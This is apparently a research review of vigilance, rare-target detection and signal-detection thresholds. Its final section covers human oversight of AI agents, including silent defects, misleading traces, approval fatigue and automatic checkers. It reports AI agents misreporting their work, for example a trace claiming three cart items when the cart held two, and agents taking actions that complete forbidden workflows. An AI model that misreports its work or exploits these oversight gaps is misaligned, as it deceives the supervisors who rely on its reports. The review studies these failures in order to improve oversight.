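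McCarley and Yamani worked on at least two of these follow-ups, so the studies are not fully independent. But Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to data from 553 people who had done a different task, and again found caution and lapses. The evidence for these two causes is now good. Sensitivity may still decline in some fast tasks that rely on memory, and Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to rule this out for every task.

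### Matching the remedy to the cause

An organisation whose monitors miss more errors late in a shift might assume that they are tired and hire more of them. That would be an expensive mistake if the monitors have only become cautious. Each cause should leave a different pattern in the records:

| Cause | Late in the watch | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Less able to tell errors from correct output | Fewer hits, more false alarms | An easier comparison, such as sound in step with the captions or fewer items per minute |
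| Less willing to flag | Fewer hits, fewer false alarms, but glaring errors still caught | Rewards for correct flags, no penalty for mistaken ones |
| Lapses | Even glaring errors missed | Shorter watches, breaks or interruptions |

Changing incentives is different from urging people to concentrate, which did nothing for Mackworth's observers. A caption monitor who expects a complaint for every needless correction has a reason to stay silent, and encouragement doesn't remove it. Monitors can also become cautious when needless corrections carry no penalty. Klein and Feltmate describe Angus Craig's analysis of 30 studies, which supported the idea that people start a watch expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Feedback about missed errors might counteract this by showing monitors when they should have made a correction.

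The National Research Council chapter reports that signals are easier to detect the longer they last, up to about four seconds. A caption display that removes each line after two seconds would therefore make the monitor's job harder than necessary, even if viewers could read it comfortably. Presenting matching signals to eye and ear together also works better than using either alone.

### What breaks restore

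Theories differ on why performance declines during a watch, so they predict that different kinds of break should help.

- *Overload* theories hold that watching is hard work and uses up limited mental resources. A break should help by allowing them to recover, so longer rests should help more, and switching to another demanding job should help little.
- *Boredom* theories hold that monotony makes people withdraw from the task. Almost any change of activity should help, including a demanding one.
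- *Mind-wandering* theories hold that attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. In Thomson's version, people keep the same mental capacity but lose control over where it goes. A brief interruption could be enough if it brings them back to the task.
- *Opportunity-cost* theories hold that people unconsciously weigh the task against other things they could be doing. A reward should work as well as a break, provided it makes continuing worthwhile.

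Boredom or mind-wandering explains the effect of the telephone call in Mackworth's experiments better than overload does, since a conversation gives the mind little rest. A 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins also supports this explanation, because the performance of people who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes declined much less than that of people who watched without a pause. But in another experiment that year, response times improved more after a longer interruption, as overload theories predict. Rewards have also improved performance, though only briefly, according to Hemmerich and colleagues. They report that letting people control the pace can help too, but a live monitor usually can't control it.

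Most researchers now accept that several causes operate at once. Breaks in a shift may not need to be long, but even a short one should take the monitor away from the stream.

The right length for a watch depends on how quickly the hit rate falls. If it drops steadily by 10 percentage points over 30 minutes and then levels off, a monitor on a two-hour watch would average 8.75 points below their starting level. If each monitor returned fully fresh, changing monitors every 30 minutes would reduce the average loss to 5 points, and changing every 15 minutes would reduce it to 2.5. The half-hour turns customary among interpreters would therefore leave more than half of the two-hour watch's loss in place. Shorter turns would reduce the loss further, but each handover also takes attention.

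With losses of this size, rotating monitors can solve only a small part of the problem, because fresh monitors also miss many errors. In the German caption experiment, groups of fresh editors left two-thirds of the wrong words uncorrected within ten minutes.

### From clock hands to meaningful text

Clock hands and flashes are a long way from a news programme. Experiments with words and numbers are closer, but their results vary enormously.

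Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Four three-digit numbers appeared every 1.5 seconds, and people pressed a key if they seemed to average above 500, which suggested an attack. Among the 180 people analysed, the estimated rate of attention lapses rose from 5% in the first four minutes to 7% in the last four. But people also became slightly better at judging the numbers, perhaps through practice, and the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point. They did not become more cautious when they were paying attention, possibly because they could remember the number 500, whereas a caption monitor has no fixed rule for when a phrase is odd enough to question.

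Other number tasks have produced much larger declines. Gyles and her co-authors cite an experiment in which the hit rate dropped by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. At most 2% of the items in that experiment were signals, compared with 20% in theirs, and they suggest this difference may matter. If it does, a monitor's hit rate could fall much faster when AI captions contain few errors than when they contain many.

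Complexity doesn't have a consistent effect either. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. But according to the National Research Council chapter, J. A. Adams and his colleagues found little or no decline over several hours with 6 to 36 sources. People still missed many signals throughout, so the lack of decline doesn't show that they monitored well.

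In Rann and Almor's simulated driving experiment, participants caught about 98% of target letters throughout, but their responses became slower. Most letters required a response, so the task was very different from waiting for a rare error. Slower responses would still matter in live captioning, where each extra second adds to the backlog.

Practice may keep some kinds of detection from declining during a watch. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could do a task automatically, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Fluent readers may notice a nonsense word just as automatically. Comparing a believable caption with remembered speech probably never becomes that automatic, so monitors may miss more of the serious errors as they tire.

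Real work can also differ from the laboratory because mistakes have consequences. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline over time. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that researchers create the decrement by imposing an artificial task on people. However, studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have found declines in realistic conditions, so high stakes alone don't prevent them. Mammogram readers also differ from people monitoring live output because an X-ray image stays on the screen while they look at it.

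The evidence on AI output doesn't include a record of hits and false alarms over a whole shift. The live-correction experiments with German captions and TED talks lasted 10 to 15 minutes and gave editors an error every few seconds, so they don't show how well someone performs in the second hour of a mostly accurate stream. The content might make the job easier, because a good speech is more interesting than a clock hand, or harder, because a monitor who becomes interested in the argument may stop checking the words. A useful experiment would run for at least an hour with professional monitors, include both obvious and believable errors, and give some monitors short breaks. It would also need to vary how often errors occur, since the number experiments suggest that this could matter more than the length of the watch.

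## Are errors missed more often when they are rare?

As speech recognition and machine translation improve, a live monitor has fewer errors to find, and each remaining error may become harder to catch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in simulated baggage images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, people missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The share of items that contain a target is called *prevalence*, and the rise in misses as targets become rare is the *low-prevalence effect*.

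People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but this cancels only part of the benefit of better software. In 1,000 bags, a screener who misses 7% of 500 tools lets 35 through, while one who misses 30% of 10 lets 3 through. Similarly, an audience will usually see fewer errors after a software upgrade. But the monitor also contributes much less, just as the screener finds 7 tools instead of 465.

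Very rare targets can be much harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of people playing a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so the rarest may also have been the hardest to see. Mitroff attributes the gap to players adjusting to how often each kind of item appeared.

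If he is right, a caption stream full of small errors won't keep a monitor alert to serious ones. Someone monitoring the automatic captioner Lexi, for example, could be busy with punctuation errors and still see only about two serious errors an hour.

### More cautious, but no less able

In July 2026, Caruso, Fox and colleagues published *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 40–60% of displays contained a target with searches in which 1–30% did, most often 2–5%. The researchers expressed each difference as *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores:

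| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The negative figures mean that people wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Researchers often call a g of 0.8 large, so −1.80 is a very large shift. But g depends on how much people differ from one another, so c itself did not necessarily move by 1.8. Sensitivity showed no reliable change.

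The shift in criterion grew with the gap in prevalence. It did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or between people with and without a time limit. Vigilance experiments from the late 1960s, which Caruso and colleagues also cite, likewise found that signal frequency affected only the criterion.

The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation, and they doubt that unpublished results could reverse the finding. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. However, their method understated the effect in some studies that tested the same people at both prevalence levels.

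Sensitivity can also change in particular tasks even when the average change is near zero. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites studies of cervical-cancer screeners and airport baggage screeners in which sensitivity apparently changed.

### What people learn from feedback

The criterion shifted more, by about 0.97 in g, in studies that told people after every display whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was no target, which probably leads people to expect none.

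Without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues had people sort items one at a time along a continuous scale. As one category became rarer, people started including items they would previously have left out, an effect called *prevalence-induced concept change*. A caption monitor might start to flag clumsy but accurate phrases once obvious errors become scarce. In 2021 Wenyu Lyu and colleagues showed that feedback could make people more cautious as a category grew rare, whereas they became less cautious without it.

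In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who received feedback missed the T more often when it was rare. The 98 who received no feedback did not, but they made more false alarms.

However, the low-prevalence effect doesn't always disappear without feedback. In the meta-analysis, the average shift of −1.80 was much larger than the 0.97 associated with feedback, so a sizeable shift probably remained without it. But in two other recent studies, of road hazards and cancerous blood cells, people without feedback showed no reliable shift in either direction.

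People who monitor live output probably get more feedback on what they flag than on what they miss. Someone who flags a caption and replays the sound learns at once whether the caption was right, but may never hear about an error they let through. This could teach them that most of their suspicions are unfounded and make them less willing to flag errors than they would be with no feedback. None of these experiments tested this kind of feedback.

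### Where should the threshold be?

Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 checks 1,000 segments, of which 20 are wrong. If the criterion (c) is 0, the monitor catches 84% of the errors (about 17) and raises false alarms on 16% of the correct segments (about 155). If c rises to 0.8, the monitor catches about 12 errors and raises about 35 false alarms.

Neither threshold is better in itself. Moving from 0.8 to 0 catches five more errors but adds 120 false alarms, or about 23 for each extra error caught. The best threshold depends on prevalence and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the usual signal detection model, the lowest total cost comes from:

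c = (1 / d′) × ln [(correct segments / wrong segments) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With 980 correct segments and 20 wrong ones, the first ratio is 49, which gives:

| Cost of one miss, counted in false alarms | Best c | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 12 | 35 |
| 49 | 0 | 17 | 155 |
| 200 | −0.7 | 19 | 375 |

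In the first row, a monitor who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would let 17 of the 20 errors through, so caution can be reasonable. If the software improved from 20% wrong segments to 2%, and the consequences of each kind of mistake stayed the same, this monitor should raise c by about 1.25 according to the formula. The low-prevalence effect is therefore not necessarily a lapse in judgement. It becomes a problem when a miss is very harmful and the monitor behaves as if it were not.

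An organisation could set different thresholds for flagging different kinds of error. Catching a wrong dose could justify hundreds of false alarms, while catching a missing apostrophe may not justify even one. Monitors could then query any doubtful number and ignore doubtful commas.

The formula treats each segment separately, but false alarms in a live stream also cause misses. Suppose segments arrive every 5 seconds and the monitor spends 8 seconds on each flag, checking nothing else meanwhile. At a c of 0, the monitor is busy with flags about 22% of the time and catches about 13 errors instead of 17. At a c of 0.8, the monitor catches about 11 instead of 12. The lower threshold now catches only two or three more errors than the higher one, so it is worth much less unless the monitor can deal with flags quickly.

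### Planting errors

An organisation can make errors seem more common by planting some. Airport security does this with *Threat Image Projection*, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener when they have found one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection improved at airports that adopted the system, but the performance data are classified.

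In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. There were 150 ordinary displays, and each target appeared in 10% of them. In one block, the researchers also planted targets in 50 extra displays, 40 with one letter and 10 with the other. In the ordinary displays, the students found the more often planted letter 79% of the time it appeared, compared with 70.5% in a block without planted targets. For the other letter, the increase from 67% to 70% was small enough to be due to chance. False alarms stayed below 2%.

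Planting targets only helped people find similar targets. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people got no better at finding the other letter. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, found something similar when people watched a changing display for discs that stayed faint too long. Asking them to also report occasional red circles did not reduce misses when the discs were rare, and it increased misses when the discs were common. So planting misspellings would probably do little to help a caption monitor catch wrong numbers.

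Becker and colleagues conclude that planting targets changed what people looked for, and did not just make them more willing to report a target. As in the vigilance experiments, the low false-alarm rate is weak evidence for this, because it could hide a change in criterion. Their eye-tracking experiment is more convincing. With planted targets, the share of targets that people missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, and people tended to look first at letters resembling the frequently planted target.

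The method would be hard to use as intensively in live captioning. A quarter of the displays were planted, which at one caption every 5 seconds would mean a planted error every 20 seconds. If each took 8 seconds to correct, the monitor would spend 40% of the time on planted errors. The software could instead reveal and remove a planted error as soon as the monitor clicked on it. It would also have to show planted errors only to the monitor, not to the audience. It is unknown whether one planted error every ten minutes would help.

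When targets are easily confused with their surroundings, planting extra ones can also cause many false alarms. In the Australian state of Victoria, two people examine each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe compared this double reading with a procedure that assigned one initial reader to each image and used the time saved for extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They told participants about the extra images, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

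In the first experiment, people looked for a letter in visual noise. They probably found more targets with the new procedure, and weak evidence suggested that their sensitivity improved. In the second, people looked for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. They again probably found more with the new procedure, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial next, but they advised against one. Each experiment had only 14 initial readers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but false alarms clearly increased in the second. In the 1,000-segment example, a 20% false-alarm rate would mean 196 needless flags.

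### Bursts of practice

Wolfe and a larger team tried another approach in 2007. People searched 1,000 baggage images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images with feedback, and half of the images in each burst contained a target. People then missed targets no more often when they were rare than during the bursts. But according to Chen and Howe, false alarms also increased, and sensitivity stayed about the same. The later studies of cervical-cancer and baggage screeners found that bursts did increase sensitivity.

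The benefit wears off over a few dozen items, and 36 captions take only three minutes. Bursts could still suit monitors who work in turns, because each could practise on an error-filled recording just before taking over. This would take no time away from the live stream, but the effect would be gone for most of a 15-minute turn.

### Rewards and altered feedback

Rewards change the costs in the formula by making a caught error worth more to the monitor. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether this helps people find rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) gave people points towards a £25 lottery and set a time limit for each search. Giving more points for rarer targets reduced misses and sped up responses but did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. An employer who rewards catches without penalising false alarms would also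 encourage needless flags.

Kunar and colleagues tested the effect of giving people false feedback about their performance. People without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a tumour that the researchers had added. After each block, one group read that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, regardless of their actual performance. This group missed fewer tumours than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and was not reliably better or worse at telling mammograms with tumours from those without. In a second experiment, the feedback also overstated how many false alarms people had raised, in the hope of reducing both kinds of error, but false alarms rose again and misses did not measurably fall.

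In the example with c at 0.8, the monitor misses about 40% of the errors, so accurate feedback might lower the threshold in the same way as false feedback. It would probably also cause more false alarms.

Appeals to conscience gave mixed results. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms. In another experiment, people who read an emotional text about the importance of finding cancer missed fewer tumours than people who read a neutral one, with no measurable increase in false alarms. This result is more encouraging than what Mackworth found when he urged people to concentrate, but each group had only 20 people.

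### Choosing and pairing monitors

Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) gave 141 students two letter searches, one with targets in 10% of displays and one with targets in 50%. Accuracy in the two searches correlated at 0.67. Accuracy with common targets, combined with tests of visual memory, vigilance, attention and introversion, explained more than half of the variation in accuracy with rare ones. A short test with many errors could therefore help an employer predict who will catch rare ones. But the students who did best with rare targets also tended to search for longer, which someone checking output as it streams can't do.

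A second monitor should help if the two miss different errors. Suppose both have a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.8, and work independently. Each would miss 42% of the errors, but only 18% would get past both. Together they would catch between 16 and 17 of the 20 errors, with about 69 false alarms. A single monitor with a c of 0 would catch about as many but would raise 155 false alarms.

A second monitor helps less if both monitors tend to miss the same errors. Chen and Howe say that in Wolfe's 2007 study, if one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and other colleagues found in 2021 that double reading reduced misses in mammograms. Becker and colleagues cite the 2007 study as evidence against double reading, while Kunar and colleagues cite it as evidence in favour. A fluent caption with the wrong number may well fool both monitors for the same reason.

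The two caption monitors might be less likely to miss the same errors if they had different jobs. One could listen for names and numbers while the other read for nonsense. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe an experiment by Tamaryn Menneer and others in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for only one type. But dividing the work would make it harder to compare the monitors' findings and estimate how many errors both had missed.

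### From pictures to streamed language

Most of these experiments used still pictures that people could examine for as long as they liked. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before calling something a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. A caption monitor can't decide how long a caption stays on screen, so the part of the low-prevalence effect that comes from giving up sooner might not apply.

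Some of the remedies may not carry over for the same reason. In Chen and Howe's letter experiment, people using the new procedure took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra time, which a live stream doesn't allow. But in Becker's eye-tracking experiment, planted targets helped even though people took no longer.

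The low-prevalence effect does not depend on people giving up early. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), by Michael Hout and others, included experiments in which items appeared in rapid succession at a set pace. According to Hadjipanayi and colleagues, people still detected rare targets less well when they could not stop early. Chan (2022) had people watch continuously for a particular colour among items that gradually changed colour, and found a similar effect of target frequency in four experiments. Paavola and Moore also found the effect in their changing display, although their "rare" events had a probability of 25%.

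Streamed language differs from all of these because the target may not be visible. A person searching for a T can find it on the screen, but a monitor can catch a believable caption error only by comparing the caption with the speech. Being more willing to flag errors can't make up for not hearing the word.

Believable errors are therefore likely to have a lower d′ than obvious ones, so any remedy that lowers the threshold will cause more false alarms for each believable error it catches. With a d′ of 2, the monitor in the example could catch 17 of the 20 errors while flagging 16% of the correct segments. With a d′ of 1, catching 17 would mean flagging half of the correct segments, or 490 false alarms.

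## Do people supervising AI agents notice plausible mistakes?

People supervising AI agents miss many plausible mistakes, even when they have time to look for them. In an October 2026 experiment, programmers fixed only 28 of 71 errors in code that seemed finished and had passed its tests. An error like this is a *silent defect*, a mistake in output that looks complete and passes the visible checks.

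### What the supervisor sees

A person supervising an AI agent usually sees a running record of the agent's work, called a *trace*. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied the trace in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. One side of the screen lists the agent's plan, each action with an explanation, and a summary of each group of actions. The other side shows the live browser and saved screenshots. The agent asks for approval before doing anything irreversible and finishes with a summary and an answer.

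Coding agents may ask for approval much more often. By default, Claude Code asks before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users who tire of this can confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage, or turn the requests off.

In the first of three small studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks in Magentic-UI at the same time. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 gave a wrong result. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

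In another task, the trace recorded that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. A supervisor who reads only the trace is in the same position as VTM's corrector, who didn't hear the English.

### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested silent defects more systematically. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect in two. In the other two, an obvious defect made the tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem.

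Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They had to pass the tests before moving on, but the instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the provided example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

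Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects. The researchers traced what happened in the other 43 cases:

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

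Most participants did check, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code or write more tests. This can help only if the person understands what the tests do and don't cover.

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Automation complacency* is monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. The 29 cases in which participants made no specific check look more like complacency, and the five in which they didn't recognise the evidence look more like bias. But participants may also have lacked the skill to choose a better test or understand its result. Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

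The 39% is an average over six particular defects, so it isn't a general hit rate. Participants resolved one defect 8% of the time and another 75%. The main results also omit how often participants wrongly suspected correct code, so they can't show whether participants failed to see the defects or were reluctant to doubt the agent.

### Confidence after a miss

Participants who missed a defect were usually confident that their code was right, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly lower after failures than after successes. An employer would therefore learn little about which work to recheck by asking supervisors how sure they were.

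Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would be more useful. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they resolved a defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. However, the ratings were a poor way to compare people, since someone who generally gave higher ratings did not necessarily check more.

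Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. They weren't typing for 62% of the time on the successful tasks and 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An organisation that measured oversight by clicks or keystrokes could reward the wrong behaviour.

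After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They resolved 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before and their confidence barely changed, but they recognised defects more often. The feedback, practice or both may have helped.

An obvious failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups did partly different tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a visible error in an otherwise accurate stream would help people catch a silent one that follows immediately, but not one that comes much later.

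### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary by having 12 people judge finished answers as right or wrong. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

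Each summary came with different tasks, so the summaries can be compared only loosely. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can make this mistake easier to make, because the sequence of steps may look sensible even when one step contains an error.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that linked the checklist to the full trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts of caught and rejected answers below follow from the reported percentages and averages:

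| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (of 48) | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The researchers suspect this was because of the checklist's green ticks, which appeared next to any requirement listed as met in the agent's trace, even if the trace was wrong.

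With so few participants, the study could have missed a real improvement. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Approving one action at a time

An approval request may leave out the information that shows an action is harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the total of some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so only someone who knows where the contents came from can see the problem.

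Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers made 12 decisions each, 960 in total, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one interface. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from each group's totals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm:

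| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 23 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33 s |

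People with more information were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and also more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of reorganising them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the reorganised facts than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a link across several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

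Even with the best interface, people let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. Supervisors at work rarely see unsafe requests, so they would probably miss a larger share, as people do with other rare targets.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test that came closer to those conditions. A research firm gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers, and once in each session the text of an approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

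These commands were clearly dangerous, so plausibility can't explain why testers missed them. Vigilance researchers associate missing even glaring errors with lapses of attention. The decline within sessions also fits this explanation, but testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, so they may have been less careful than with their own files.

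Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total to just 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approval requests with the checker, and the comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands each would have blocked. Even so, the testers' hit rate of 13.6% is very low for a safeguard that many users rely on.

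### Experts checking an AI judge

People with relevant expertise also miss errors in finished AI judgements. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's ratings and explanations, and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points, and 26 of these changes were suitable for analysis.

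The experts disagreed with wrong ratings 44% of the time and with correct ones 10% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught larger errors more often, objecting to 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four. An error of four points turns the lowest possible rating into the highest, yet the experts let almost half of these pass. They had already watched and rated the videos, and the instructions told them to verify the AI's ratings rather than copy them.

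Experts revised their own ratings 21% of the time after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% of the time after seeing a correct one. An expert who rejects a wrong AI rating has no reason to change their own, so the low revision rate is not necessarily a failure. But an organisation that looked only at the final ratings would not learn that the expert had found an error in the AI's.

Some ratings were matters of taste, and the experts often disagreed with one another before they saw the AI's ratings. The task is therefore more like judging quality than checking a number against a source. The AI's unaltered ratings reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The AI also detected a mistake in a biology video that all 12 experts had missed.

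### Approval habits at work

Outside experiments, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic. About half of the active users of its command-line version have set a rule to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests turned off.

As users gain experience, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users automatically approve all actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's text, reports that people with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

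Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting, and people who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may differ from those who stop. An interruption also doesn't show that the user caught an error, since they may just have wanted to add an instruction.

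In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said there was at least one type of action that they often approved without looking closely. Developers were least likely to do this when an agent asked to open sensitive files, such as those containing secrets (21%), and most likely when it asked to go online or use connected tools (36%).

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully did not necessarily review its actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. An action such as deleting data or reading a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code may not reveal it.

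*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined another survey with 18 interviews. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

### Fading attention or sensible selection?

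One of two plausible explanations for these habits is that supervisors gradually stop paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues favour this view and cite what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine needs help. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful with requests over time.

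The other explanation is that supervisors save their attention for the decisions that matter. Reviewing 200 requests would take 110 minutes at the 33 seconds per request that people took with Hossain's best interface. In the same survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said they put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

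Claude Code's 97% approval rate could mean that users approve requests without checking them, or that they check carefully and find few problems. If only one request in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect supervisor would approve 99%. Users reject plans much more often, which suggests they still pay attention to some decisions, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

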